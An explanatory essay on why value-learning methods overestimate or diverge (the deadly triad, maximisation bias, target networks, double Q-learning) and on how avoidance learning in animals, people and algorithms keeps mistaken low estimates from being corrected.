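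*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains the danger with an example that John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published in 1997. State X leads to state Y, and there is never any reward. The program has a single weight, w, and values X at w and Y at 2w. The correct values are both zero, which the program can represent exactly by setting w to 0.

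Now suppose the program updates X over and over and never updates Y. Let w start at 10, with γ at 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1. X is worth 10 and Y is worth 20, so the TD error is 0.99 × 20 − 10 = 9.8, and w rises to 10.98. That would have closed part of the gap if Y had stayed where it was, but Y is now worth 21.96. The next error is about 10.8, larger than the last. In general

new w = w × [1 + 0.1 × (2γ − 1)]

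so w grows by 9.8% per update and passes 100,000 within 100 updates. The term 2γ − 1 is positive whenever γ exceeds 0.5. A smaller learning rate only slows the growth. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls zero a "repelling equilibrium" in an example of this type: a weight of exactly zero would stay there, but any other weight moves away.

The growth needs three ingredients, and in this example removing any one of them stops it.

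- **Function approximation.** If X and Y had separate entries, Y would stay at 20 and X would climb to 19.8 and stop. Both values would be wrong, but neither would grow further.
- **Bootstrapping.** If the program learned from the final outcome, which is always zero, w would shrink by 10% at every update.
- **Off-policy data.** This is data that does not match the behaviour the program is evaluating. An agent that really went from X to Y would also have to leave Y. If Y led to the end of the episode with no reward, the update there would cut w by 40%, and each complete trip would leave w at about two-thirds of its starting size.

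Researchers call the combination of bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data the deadly triad. Leemon Baird built a well-known example in 1995, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes as five outer states that all lead to a single inner one. The program samples the states equally often, although the behaviour it is evaluating would keep it in the inner state, and its weights grow without bound. A neural network that bootstraps can become unstable even on data from its own behaviour, so the survey's claim that any two of the three ingredients are safe together is too strong for neural networks. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) splits the condition for stability into a part that depends on off-policy data and a part that depends on how sharply the value function curves as its weights change,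 and either part can fail.

### How often does it happen in practice?

Q-learning, one of the most widely studied methods in the field, is off-policy by design. It keeps a value for each action in each situation, written Q, and updates it towards

r + γ × (the highest Q among the actions available next)

Q-learning estimates the results of always choosing the action that looks best, even while the agent tries other actions to explore. The deep Q-network (DQN) does this with a neural network trained on stored experience from earlier in learning. It therefore combines the three ingredients that can make learning unstable: approximating values, updating estimates from other estimates, and learning about one way of acting from data produced by another. DQN still learned to play many Atari video games.

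Van Hasselt and colleagues tested 336 versions of DQN for instability, running each version three times on each of 57 Atari games. They limited every reward to between −1 and 1 and set the discount factor γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. Among the versions that used plain Q-learning, 61% of runs produced estimates above 100. Estimates often passed a million. But the estimates never grew without bound, and most of the inflated ones later fell back below 100.

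The X and Y example can recover in the same way. If the program also learns a second number, u, and values each state at w times its feature plus u, the values shoot up and then return to zero. Extra flexibility is only part of the explanation, though, because van Hasselt and colleagues expected larger networks to behave more like tables but found them less stable. Unlimited growth seems rare in programs of this kind, at least in runs of about 20 million frames. But a state's value is often wrong by a factor of thousands for part of training, and during that time it rewards whatever leads to that state.

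### Picking the highest estimate

Some of that inflation comes from how Q-learning values a situation rather than from shared weights. Q-learning uses the highest of its estimates for the available actions, and the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high. Suppose ten actions are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54, an error called maximisation bias. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) credits Sebastian Thrun and colleagues with identifying the resulting overestimation, and *ADDQ* (2025) shows in a simple decision problem that it gets worse with more actions and more variable rewards.

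Bootstrapping passes the error back along the chain. With γ at 0.9, the estimated value of an action that leads to this situation is too high by 0.9 × 1.54, or about 1.39. If that action is one of ten equally good ones with errors of the same size, the highest estimate at the earlier step averages 1.39 + 1.54, or about 2.9. Discounting keeps this average finite, but far enough back along the chain it approaches 1.54/(1 − 0.9), or about 15, even though this world contains no reward.

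When Q-learning stores its values in a table, it still ends up with the right ones, because the errors average out if the learner keeps sampling every action and gradually lowers its learning rate. A neural network keeps making errors because its weights never fit every situation at once. Overestimation does damage when it raises the value of a poor action above that of a good one, but it is harmless if it raises all the values by the same amount, since the agent's choices depend only on which is highest.

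### Holding the target still

In both the X and Y example and maximisation bias, the program learns from a target that its own errors have distorted. DQN's main defence is a target network, a copy of the value network that supplies the predictions in the target. The program keeps this copy fixed while it trains the main network, often for thousands of updates, and then updates the copy to match. Raising the value of X therefore doesn't raise the target for X until the copy is updated.

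Freezing the copy had a large effect on Atari. Van Hasselt and colleagues found impossible values least often in the two versions whose predictions came from a target network. But freezing the copy does not stop w from growing in the X and Y example. While the copy's weight is fixed, w moves towards 1.98 (0.99 × 2) times that weight. The program then renews the copy, and w nearly doubles again. Even if the program updates Y as often as X, w can still grow for ever. If Y leads only back to itself, w settles at about 1.19 times the frozen weight before each renewal.

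*Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) explains why some demonstrations had looked more hopeful. A target network prevents divergence in Baird's example, but only because the features there are rich enough to represent any set of values, as a table can. With less expressive features, the method also needs truncation, which limits predictions to the range that the rewards allow. Truncation stops the growth but does not make the remaining values accurate. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) proved in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* that several methods converge if a target network is combined with a penalty on large weights. However, the methods converge to the solution of the penalised problem, which generally differs from that of the original problem.

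*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) gives a proof without these additions for Q-learning with values that are weighted sums of features. It shows that if the process would be stable when the program fitted each frozen target completely, then any sufficiently long wait between copies leads to the exact solution of the equation the program is trying to solve. The X and Y example fails that condition because each complete fit multiplies w by 1.19. Lee's result therefore supports the practitioners' belief in target networks only for problems that meet the condition.

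Waiting longer between updates slows learning. Weissmann and colleagues tried different intervals on a small grid world and a simulated lunar lander. With short intervals, learning sometimes failed entirely. With medium ones it was fast but then stalled, and with long ones it was slow but succeeded. Early in training, the values are so far off that even a rough update improves them, but later updates have to be more exact. They proved that when the values are stored in a table, the best schedule lengthens the interval by a constant factor each time. Their experiments suggest that this schedule also steadies neural networks, which the proof does not cover.

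Some programs now work without a target network. Gallici and colleagues use layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside the network to a standard size, together with a penalty on large weights. They proved that this combination converges, under assumptions about the network's form and the size of its weights. It also converged on Baird's example, where the version without it failed. They point out that a program can converge and still have inaccurate values. Their program matched much more complex ones on Atari and trained up to 50 times faster than DQN, partly because it plays many copies of a game at once and needs no store of old experience.

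Other recent work is mixed. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) removed the target network and added a related kind of normalisation on one simulated walking task, and found faster early learning but about the same final performance. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) uses layer normalisation but still keeps a slowly changing copy of the critic. Target networks are still a sensible default, though no longer indispensable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, reasonably concludes that DQN succeeded because its safeguards made learning stable enough in practice, without removing the underlying instability.

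### Using a second opinion

A frozen copy does little to reduce maximisation bias, because the highest of its estimates is still likely to be too high. Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates. It uses one set to choose the action with the highest estimate and the other to estimate that action's value. If the errors in the two sets are independent, an action overestimated in one is no more likely than any other to be overestimated in the other. A more cautious version, clipped double Q-learning, uses the smaller of the two estimates for the chosen action.

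The table gives the average result of each method in two simple cases, with independent standard normal errors in every estimate.

| Method | Ten actions, all worth 0 | Two actions, worth 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the best action | 0 | 1 |
| Highest estimate in one set | 1.54 | 1.20 |
| Choose with one set, value with the other | 0 | 0.76 |
| Smaller of the two estimates for the chosen action | −0.05 | 0.42 |

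Double estimation removes the bias when all the actions are equally good. When one is better, using one set of estimates to choose the action sometimes leads to the worse one (about 24% of the time here). The other set gives that action its true, lower value on average, so the result is too low, and clipping lowers it further.

Neural networks rarely have two independent sets of estimates. In Double DQN, the usual adaptation, the main network chooses the action and the target network values it, but the target network is an old copy of the main one and shares many of its errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. Their program trains two sets of estimates, each learning from the other's valuations. It overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 games and performed better in 47. Its overall score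 was 31% higher, but it ran 11% slower.

Making the sets more independent did not improve play. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave each set its own network, the estimates often became too low and the gain over Double DQN fell to 23%. Also giving each network its own store of experience reduced overestimation further but made the program play much worse. Each network then had less data to learn from, which probably hurt play more than the bias had. The results support using double estimation to improve learning, but not using the size of the bias to measure how well a program has learned.

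Correcting the overestimation bias also makes runaway values less likely. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested a version on Atari games that corrected for overestimation but took its predictions from the network it was training rather than from a frozen target. Impossible values appeared in 33% of its runs, compared with 61% for plain Q-learning.

### Valuing the unknown low

The program that Nagarajan and colleagues built can only choose from a fixed list of actions. For tasks such as controlling a robot's joints, where actions vary continuously, many designers use actor-critic programs with clipped double Q-learning. They accept that this method can make values too low, because underestimates usually spread less than overestimates. An agent tends to choose an overrated action, and the inflated value spreads to everything that leads to that action. The agent usually passes over an underrated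 action for another one, so less of the error spreads. However, an agent that underrates a good action may stop trying it and never correct the error.

Caution matters most in offline learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of records and so cannot correct an overrated option by trying it and getting less reward than expected. To counter this, Conservative Q-learning adds a term to the training objective that pushes values down. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline learning, ranks it among the best-performing offline methods and says that some form of pessimism is often necessary when the records cover only some of the possible actions.

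The case for pessimism, which means training on deliberately low targets, is weaker for a program that can test its estimates by acting. For such programs, the tutorial names normalisation and resetting, which restarts part of the network during training, as possible replacements. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* still uses pessimism, however.

### Shortening the chain

All these corrections leave the number of links unchanged, and small errors can add up over many links. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested this on simulated combination locks with 256 to 4,096 states in a row. The right action moves the agent one state forward, a wrong one sends it back to the start, and the agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches the end. One program updated each state's value from the predicted value of the next state. The other added up the rewards over 64 steps before it used a prediction,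 so in the longest lock a value had to pass through 64 links rather than 4,096.

The one-step program got worse much faster as the lock grew longer. Its TD errors were about as small as those of the 64-step program, but its values were much less accurate, especially far from the end. A small TD error shows only that neighbouring values agree, and a long chain of values can agree closely while all of them are wrong. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks helped little or not at all. The same work also tested an actor-critic program on simulated robot tasks with up to a billion recorded steps. On many of these tasks, it did much better when it added up the rewards over several steps before using a prediction.

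Van Hasselt and colleagues had likewise found fewer impossible values with longer steps. However, longer steps can make the updates noisier, because each one includes more chance events. Each update also depends more on what the agent did when it collected the data, good or bad. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the horizon is shortened so that a program learns only from segments of fixed length, the program may be unable to tell the best behaviour from a worse one, even in a simple world without chance and with unlimited data.

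## Why do animals keep avoiding a danger that has gone?

A rat that presses a lever for food gets a pellet, but an animal that avoids an electric shock gets nothing. If the experimenter switches the shock off for good, a successful response is still followed by no shock, just as before. Yet animals learn to avoid shocks quickly, and some keep responding for hundreds of trials after the last shock. This raises the question of how something that does not happen can affect what an animal does, which Lloyd and Dayan (2016), in *Safety out of control*, describe as perhaps the most venerable puzzle in the study of aversive learning.

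According to the most influential explanation, the animal is working for a conditioned reinforcer. If a signal of shock frightens the animal, getting rid of the signal may act as a reward, whether or not a shock would have followed.

### Dogs that kept jumping

In 1953 the psychologists Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne published experiments on dogs in a box divided in two by a barrier. The light above the dog went out, and ten seconds later a strong shock came through the floor on that side. The dog could escape the rest of the shock by jumping the barrier after it began, but if it jumped within the ten seconds, it ended the warning and avoided the shock entirely. After only a few shocks, most dogs jumped in time on every trial.

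Solomon and Wynne, working with Leon Kamin, then disconnected the shock. Dogs kept jumping for 200 trials and tended to jump sooner as the trials went by. Skinner's rats, by contrast, slowed to a low rate of pressing within an hour after their lever stopped producing food.

Punishing an avoidance response does not reliably stop it either. *Punishment* (Solomon, 1964) reports that when experimenters punish the response with the same kind of shock they used to teach it, it at first grows stronger. It may weaken after several punishments, but not always. Carlsmith trained some rats to run to avoid a shock and others to run to avoid a loud horn, then punished both for running. Rats punished with the unfamiliar stimulus stopped running sooner than rats punished with the one they had learned to avoid. The response seems to last longer when the test resembles training, as with Bugelski's clicking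 lever.

### Mowrer's two factors

Early researchers treated avoidance as a Pavlovian reflex. Vladimir Bekhterev's dogs lifted a leg at a signal that had come before a shock, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a metronome. But Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015) point out in *Avoidance learning* that Pavlov's dogs got their food whether or not they salivated, whereas an avoiding animal's response determines whether the shock comes. That makes avoidance look instrumental, and an instrumental response needs a reward. Behaviourists of the time would not accept the missing shock as the reward, because then an event that never occurred would be the cause of behaviour.

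In the 1940s the American psychologist O. H. Mowrer proposed a two-factor theory to explain avoidance. The animal first learns to fear the signal through Pavlovian conditioning. Through instrumental conditioning, it then learns to do whatever ends the signal or takes it further away, because doing so reduces its fear. This relief rewards the response, and Mowrer regarded the absence of the shock as a by-product. The theory therefore relies only on events that the animal experiences. It also suggests why punishing the dogs might backfire, since another shock adds to the fear that jumping relieves.

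Two-factor theory also influenced treatment. In exposure therapy, a patient repeatedly faces a feared situation. Therapists have often kept patients there until the fear subsides, because they reasoned that the relief of leaving while afraid would reward leaving. In the studies that Krypotos and colleagues cite, however, patients improved about as much whether they ended a session afraid or calm.

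### Less fear, but no less avoidance

If fear drives avoidance, an animal that is no longer afraid should stop avoiding. In 1963 Kamin, Brimer and Black measured fear separately from avoidance. They trained rats until they had avoided a shock 1, 3, 9 or 27 times in a row. They then sounded the warning signal while the rats were pressing a lever for food, since frightened rats press less. The signal suppressed pressing less after 27 successive avoidances than after 9.

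The rats' fear had therefore fallen, though not disappeared, while they were avoiding perfectly. The remaining fear could have been enough to keep them avoiding, as Mowrer's theory requires. But the theory does not explain why a response should stay at full strength while its reward, the relief from fear, is shrinking.

Krypotos and colleagues see a stronger objection in the dog experiments. After the dogs had learned to jump, the experimenters repeatedly presented the signal without shock. This normally reduces fear, but the dogs kept jumping. Their fear returned when the experimenters prevented them from jumping. The dogs may have been calm only because they could jump. If so, the treatment had not taught them that the signal was harmless.

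### Avoiding without a warning

Two-factor theory also needs a signal that the response can end. But Murray Sidman showed that rats learn to avoid shocks that come at fixed intervals with no signal. Mowrer's defenders replied that the passage of time can serve as a signal. If shocks come every 20 seconds, the feeling that 18 seconds have passed could become frightening, and a lever press that postpones the shock would remove that feeling.

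In 1966, Richard Herrnstein and Philip Hineline designed an experiment to rule out escape from a warning signal as the explanation for avoidance. Their rats received shocks at irregular times. Pressing a lever switched the rat to a second irregular schedule with fewer shocks, which lasted until the next shock. A shock could still follow a press immediately, and no moment reliably came before a shock, so the rats had no warning signal to escape. They still learned to press. Herrnstein and Hineline concluded that the lower rate of shocks was itself the reward. A defender of conditioned reinforcement can answer that the feel of the lever was followed by a longer wait on average, which would make it a weak signal of safety.

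Animals can learn to avoid a danger even when their response does not end the warning signal, as they readily did in several experiments that Krypotos and colleagues describe.

Some avoidance may need no reward. Robert Bolles argued that an animal that had to learn to avoid predators by trial and error would not survive the first few trials. He proposed that frightened animals rely on a small set of inborn defences, such as fleeing, freezing and fighting. In support of this, rats learn to avoid shock much faster when they have to run than when they have to move their tails.

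An experiment with people also suggests that learning that something is dangerous can be enough to make them avoid it. Krypotos and colleagues showed participants two shapes, one always followed by a shock and the other never. They then took off the electrodes and asked them to make responses that stood for approaching or avoiding the shapes. Participants were faster at avoiding the shape that had preceded shock and approaching the other than at doing the reverse, even though neither response had ever prevented a shock or removed a shape.

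Inborn defences cannot be the whole explanation either. Rats can slowly learn to avoid shock by rearing in a running wheel, even though rearing is of little use against a predator. They also learn bar-pressing faster when it gives them access to a safe place than when it only cancels the shock. That difference is hard to explain unless something about safety is rewarding.

### Safety as a reward

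If a warning signal becomes frightening because shock follows it, signals that reliably precede a shock-free period should become reassuring. The far side of the box and the feeling of having just jumped are both signals of this kind. On this view, avoidance produces positive conditioned reinforcers, and the animal works for them much as a rat works for a sound that has preceded sucrose. These can reinforce the response even if it doesn't end the warning.

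Animals learn about signals of safety. Robert Rescorla and Vincent LoLordo trained dogs to jump a barrier and separately taught them that one tone preceded shock and another preceded its absence. The dogs jumped more during the tone for shock and less during the tone for safety. Rats also prefer a compartment in which a light precedes each unavoidable shock to one in which shocks come unannounced. Both compartments deliver the same number of shocks, but in the one with the light, the rat is safe whenever the light is off. These results show that safety signals reduce defensive behaviour and that animals prefer predictable danger to unpredictable danger. They are less direct evidence that a safety signal can reward a response. Showing that would require a test like those with the sucrose sound.

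Martin Seligman and James Johnston explained avoidance by expectation instead of reward. In their theory, the animal learns to expect a shock if it does not respond and no shock if it does, and it prefers no shock. A dog that always jumps never finds out what would happen if it stayed, so it keeps expecting a shock indefinitely, even if it is no longer afraid. This is a simple explanation of why avoidance persists, but the theory does not explain how fear and expectation are related, so it cannot account for the return of fear in dogs that could not jump.

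Peter Lovibond's later version fills this gap by attributing fear to what the animal expects. A dog that can jump expects no shock and is calm, but if it is kept from jumping, it expects the shock and becomes afraid again. Lovibond assumes that this learning consists of explicit knowledge of which events follow which. That assumption fits people well, since they can also learn to avoid things from a warning or by watching someone else, but it is harder to test in rats.

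Jan De Houwer and colleagues tested what people learn about an avoidance response. Participants learned that pressing a key prevented the shock that normally followed a certain stimulus. The experimenters then sometimes delivered a shock after the key press when the stimulus was absent. Participants still expected fewer shocks when they could press the key in the presence of the stimulus, even though the added shocks should have made the key a poor signal of safety. They seem to have learned that pressing the key prevented the shock that followed that particular stimulus, not that the key signalled safety in general.

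Anthony Dickinson and colleagues combine reward and expectation in a dual-system theory. One system tracks how the rate of shocks changes with the animal's rate of responding and produces deliberate avoidance, which would explain the behavior of Herrnstein and Hineline's rats. The other forms habits, rewarded by the safety signals that a response produces, which would explain why animals keep responding after the danger has gone. Because either system can control behavior, researchers need independent evidence of which one is doing so before they can use the theory to predict how a particular animal will behave.

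### How learned values keep avoidance going

The actor-critic account derives relief, safety and fading fear from the same TD error. Suppose a shock is worth −10, a jump −1 and the safe side of the box 0, with no discounting. After many inescapable shocks, a rat values every moment between the signal and the shock at −10. When it first jumps at the signal, the error is −1 + 0 − (−10) = +9, which strengthens jumping. The safe side has no food or other attraction, but it is much better than the rat expected. Lloyd and Dayan likewise stress the difference between a state that is better and one that is good.

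Once the rat jumps reliably, the value of the signal rises to about −1, the penalty for jumping. The rat has lost most of its fear of the signal, as in the experiment by Kamin, Brimer and Black. Further jumps produce no error, so they leave the strength of the response unchanged. But the rat no longer experiences the moments that would follow the signal if it stayed, so their value remains −10. If the rat hesitates, it moves from a state worth −1 to one worth −10, and the error of −9 punishes hesitation even without a shock.

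*Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulation of an animal learning to avoid a shock. A light comes on in state 1, and the animal then passes through states 2 to 5 to state 6, where the shock comes about ten seconds after the light. In the first trials, the animal cannot escape and always receives the shock. Then the shock stops for good, and at the same time the animal becomes able to jump to safety at any point before state 6, for a small penalty. It quickly learns to jump as soon as the light comes on. From then on it rarely visits the later states, so their values change very slowly.

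Rodents given the same treatment behaved similarly. They jumped sooner and sooner over the first 20 trials after the shocks stopped, and they kept avoiding for many trials after that, although there were no longer any shocks to prevent. The animals learned a new response for a consequence that mattered only because of earlier training. This supports the idea that a consequence with learned value can reward avoidance, although an animal that only expected a shock would have jumped too.

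Avoidance eventually faded. After 270 trials without shock, the animals were staying in the compartment past the time when the shock used to come. Moutoussis and colleagues attribute this to occasional late jumps, which their simulation also produces. Suppose the rat in the example above hesitates and jumps from state 2. The jump leads to a total of −1 instead of the expected −10, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the value of state 2 rises to −5.5. After a second late jump it is −3.25. Waiting that long is now less frightening, so the rat does it more often and begins to reach state 3, whose value rises in the same way. The rat jumps later and later until it stops jumping.

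Solomon's dogs showed no such decline in 200 trials. The model can explain this if the dogs hardly ever jumped late, and a very strong shock would make hesitation rare. This is only a possible explanation, because the speed of extinction in the simulation depends on how often the modeller lets the simulated animal make mistakes.

### Why avoidance alone cannot make a false fear grow

The slow fading poses a problem for theories of anxiety disorders, in which avoidance often lasts for years and may become more severe. Moutoussis and colleagues argue that avoidance can delay the correction of a false belief but cannot by itself strengthen it. Their example is a patient they call Susie, who avoided coffee shops because she thought everyone there was well dressed and would mock her clothes.

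Suppose Susie gives a probability p to the coffee shop being safe. If it is dangerous, a visit without any precautions still has some probability q of passing off without trouble. After one uneventful visit, Bayes' rule changes her belief in safety to

new p = p / [p + q(1 − p)]

The result is higher than p whenever p is between 0 and 1 and q is less than 1. If Susie starts out 10% confident that the shop is safe, and thinks she would be mocked on half her visits to a dangerous shop, her confidence should rise to 18% after one uneventful visit, 31% after two and 78% after five. Staying at home leaves p unchanged. As long as she sometimes goes in without precautions and nothing happens, her fear should decline, however slowly.

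Something else must therefore sustain or increase the fear. Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that anxious people may treat an uneventful visit as a near miss. Gamblers who roll a five when they need a six sometimes feel that they nearly won, and they keep playing. Susie might likewise take her anxiety in the coffee shop as a sign that she nearly came to harm. She would then be ignoring the possibility that the shop is safe, which amounts to setting p in the equation to zero, and no evidence can raise it from there. Moutoussis and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and propose testing it with a gambling task in which players narrowly escape large losses, to see whether a near loss affects the brain like a real one.

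### Preventing the response

An animal may keep avoiding a danger because it never discovers that the danger has gone. An experimenter can make it discover this by blocking its escape, a procedure called response prevention. Solomon, Kamin and Wynne put a sheet of glass across the barrier, so that a dog had to stay where it was through the signal and the time when the shock used to come. Later work, including experiments by Morrie Baum, found that animals usually avoid less afterwards.

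The simulation reproduces this effect. When Moutoussis and colleagues removed the jump, the simulated animal had to pass through all six states without a shock, and the states lost some of their negative value. They only had to lose enough for the animal to stay put occasionally once the jump was available again, because it could then learn the rest from its own experience.

Therapists use the same principle in exposure with response prevention, the first-line treatment for adults with obsessive-compulsive disorder in England. Patients gradually enter a situation they fear and agree not to do the things they normally do there to prevent harm. Susie had a gentler treatment, in which she stood outside a coffee shop for an hour, out of sight, and noted what people wore. Most were casually dressed, and she said that this alone gave her the courage to start going in. She had corrected her belief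 by watching from outside, which a rat in a box cannot do.

Response prevention brings back fear at first, as it did in the dogs, and people can refuse to go through with that. In a study of 2,606 patients, about three in ten completed fewer than eight sessions of prolonged exposure, and clinicians blamed distress or avoidance for 45% of dropouts. Patients can also comply outwardly while protecting themselves in less obvious ways. Krypotos and colleagues give the example of someone who fears having a panic attack on a plane and will fly only with a tranquilliser in their pocket. If no attack comes, the passenger may credit the pill and keep refusing to fly without it.

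Even complete response prevention does not end avoidance in every animal. In earlier experiments, about a quarter of the rats kept avoiding at a high rate after extinction, and one of those experiments included response prevention.

### Does avoidance always preserve fear?

Therapists usually discourage avoidance because they assume that it maintains fear, and laboratory experiments with people generally support this assumption. When a signal is no longer followed by shock, people who can still make an avoidance response lose less of their fear of the signal. But López-Moraga, Luyten and Beckers (2024), in *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, found no such effect in a task where avoiding meant giving up food.

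The rats were hungry and had learned to press a lever for pellets. A 30-second tone then sounded at intervals, and the rats received a shock through the floor during its last two seconds. A rat could avoid the shock by stepping onto a small plastic platform, but the platform was in the corner opposite the lever, so the rat earned no pellets while standing there. Each of these rats had a partner with no platform, which received close to the same pattern of tones and shocks however it behaved. This yoked design separates the effect of being able to avoid the shocks from the effect of the shocks themselves.

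After two days of training, López-Moraga and colleagues turned off the shock and measured how much the rats froze at the tone and how much the tone reduced their pressing. Each of the three experiments began with 24 rats.

| Experiment | Platform for the avoiders during extinction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Removed for four days | Both groups' fear declined to a similar degree |
| 2 | Present for four days | Both groups' fear declined to a similar degree, and the avoiders used the platform less |
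| 3 | Present for two days, after an extra session of unavoidable shocks before training | Freezing fell significantly in the avoiders but not in their partners |

The first experiment tested whether having had some control over the shocks would help the rats learn that the danger had passed, and found little support for this. It did not test the opposite idea, that continued avoidance protects fear, because removing the platform also prevented the response. The other two experiments bear directly on the therapists' assumption. In the second, López-Moraga and colleagues had expected the platform to slow extinction, but it did not. When they retested the third group a week after its last extinction session, fear had partly returned in both avoiders and partners.

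One proposed explanation for the difference is how much the animal loses by avoiding. A dog loses almost nothing by jumping a barrier, whereas a rat on the platform misses meals and so has a reason to test whether it still needs to stay there. This fits the finding that people avoid less, and lose their fear faster, when they lose time or money by avoiding. However, the experiments included no group that could avoid without losing anything, so they cannot show that the loss was responsible.

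Other features of the task may have helped the rats to learn. The platform did not switch off the tone, so even a rat on the platform heard the whole tone without a shock. By the end of training, the rats were also spending only 70 to 75% of the tone on the platform. In the simulation by Moutoussis and colleagues, lapses in avoidance allow an animal to correct its values, and these rats had many opportunities to lapse.

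The training was also short. In the second experiment no rat met the criterion for persistent avoidance, and in the third only 2 of 11 met a comparable one. About a quarter of the rats persisted in earlier experiments with this task, which used ten days of training. López-Moraga and colleagues could not train for that long, because once the avoiders stopped getting shocks, their partners would have stopped getting them too, and in effect begun extinction early. The experiments had about 12 rats in each group, so they could have missed a modest effect. All of the rats were male, and another study with the same task found that females were slower to give up the platform.

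## How does avoidance prevent a learner from correcting its mistakes?

A dog that always jumps the barrier never discovers that the shock is off. The same failure can happen without fear, in any learner that chooses by its own estimates and sees only the results of what it chooses. Such a learner keeps choosing an option it overestimates, so the results correct the estimate, but it stops choosing an option it underestimates, so that estimate stays too low. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on one again, even if it was cold.

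### Giving up too early

Suppose a learner chooses between a safe option that always pays 0 and a risky one that pays +3 or −1 with equal chance. The risky option is worth 1 on average, so the learner should take it every time. But suppose it tries the risky option once, then always picks whichever option has the higher average payoff so far. Half of such learners get −1 on the first try and switch to the safe option. They never go back, because they learn nothing more about the risky option while choosing the safe one.

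The other half get +3 and continue. A few of them later lose often enough to pull their average below zero, which brings the total share that give up to about 54%. The rest end up with an estimate close to the correct value of 1. The final estimate averages about 0 across all the learners, even though each one simply averaged its own payoffs.

With the payoffs reversed, the risky option pays +1 or −3, an average of −1. Half the learners start with a good impression of it. They keep choosing it, but all of them eventually lose enough to stop.

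Continued exploration corrects the mistake in the first case. If the learner takes the option with the lower estimate on one trial in ten, then after a first outcome of −1 it needs between two and three more tries on average to bring its estimate back to zero or above. It therefore returns to the risky option after about 24 trials. It may lapse again, but exploration ends each lapse in the same way. In the long run it earns about 0.9 per trial, because a tenth of its trials go to the safe option. Learners that never explore earn about 0.46 on average.

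Denrell and March argue that the effect makes learners avoid risky and novel options even if they have no preference for caution. They also found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias. If learners in the example waited for three results before judging, only one in eight would have a negative average. But slow learners also stay longer with options that really are bad.

The same thing can happen when an AI system works on improving itself. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) analyses a program that repeatedly revises the software around a video-understanding model. If the first trial of a new idea does worse than the current version, the program drops the idea and reconsiders it with a probability of only 7.6%. First trials also understate new ideas, by an estimated 1.01 percentage points. The chance of losing an idea for good is

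Φ((ω − Δ) / σ) × (1 − ρ)

where Δ is the idea's true advantage, ω the understatement, σ the noise in a trial, ρ the chance of reconsidering, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. For an idea worth 0.65 points, with noise of 1.65, this comes to 54%. Without the understatement it would still be 32%. In 6 of 12 runs of one type the program never expanded its budget, which fits the model, but 12 runs are too few to show that the understatement is real.

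### Trying an option less often is enough

Many learners do not abandon an option completely. For example, an animal that prefers one plant will still come across others while it searches. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) shows that the bias persists in such cases.

In Denrell's example, payoffs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples. If their average is positive, it takes ten more; otherwise, it takes one more. It then averages all its samples. The final averages have a mean of −0.141, and 58.7% of them are negative.

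The reason is that later samples dilute a good start more than a bad one. If the first two payoffs average 1, ten further payoffs worth 0 on average bring the estimate down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, a single further payoff brings it only to −2/3. When the learner's cut-off is the true mean, the average error is

−σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)]

where k is the size of the first sample, and h and l are the sizes of the second sample after a good and a bad start. The error grows in proportion to σ, so more variable options suffer more.

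Denrell proves that the average estimate is too low for any distribution of payoffs if a better start always leads to a larger second sample. The result also covers learners that give recent payoffs more weight, as those with a fixed learning rate do. A learner that sampled more after a bad start would give estimates that are too high on average. In either case the error fades as samples accumulate, unlike in complete avoidance.

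A Bayesian learner does better because it takes the size of its sample into account. Averaged over many such learners, the final belief equals the mean of the prior, the belief they all started with. But when the payoffs and the prior are both normal, more than half of the learners finish below that mean, and the minority who finish above it do so by a larger margin on average.

### The same trap in people

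Rich and Gureckis (2015) report in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* that the simplest form of the hot stove effect, with one risky option, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa also describes the evidence as mixed. One likely reason is that people explore more when they know they can learn about an option only by trying it.

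Rich and Gureckis found a stronger trap in a task where a bee's features fully determined whether it was dangerous. They asked 101 people to play beekeepers and decide from a bee's appearance whether to harvest its hive. Harvesting from friendly bees earned them 2 cents, and harvesting from dangerous ones cost them 10. Each bee had four features, but only two mattered, and only one combination of those two was dangerous. People can easily adopt a rule that is only partly right. Someone stung by a striped bee with double wings may decide to avoid all striped bees, and will then never learn that those with single wings are friendly.

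One group saw results only for the hives they harvested, while the other also learned what each hive they avoided would have yielded. In a later test without feedback, the first group chose correctly 71.5% of the time and the second 81.5%. The first group also relied more on a single feature. In Rich and Gureckis's simulations of the task, a learner that received just as little feedback, but about randomly chosen hives, did not fall into the trap, so the problem was which results were missing rather than how many.

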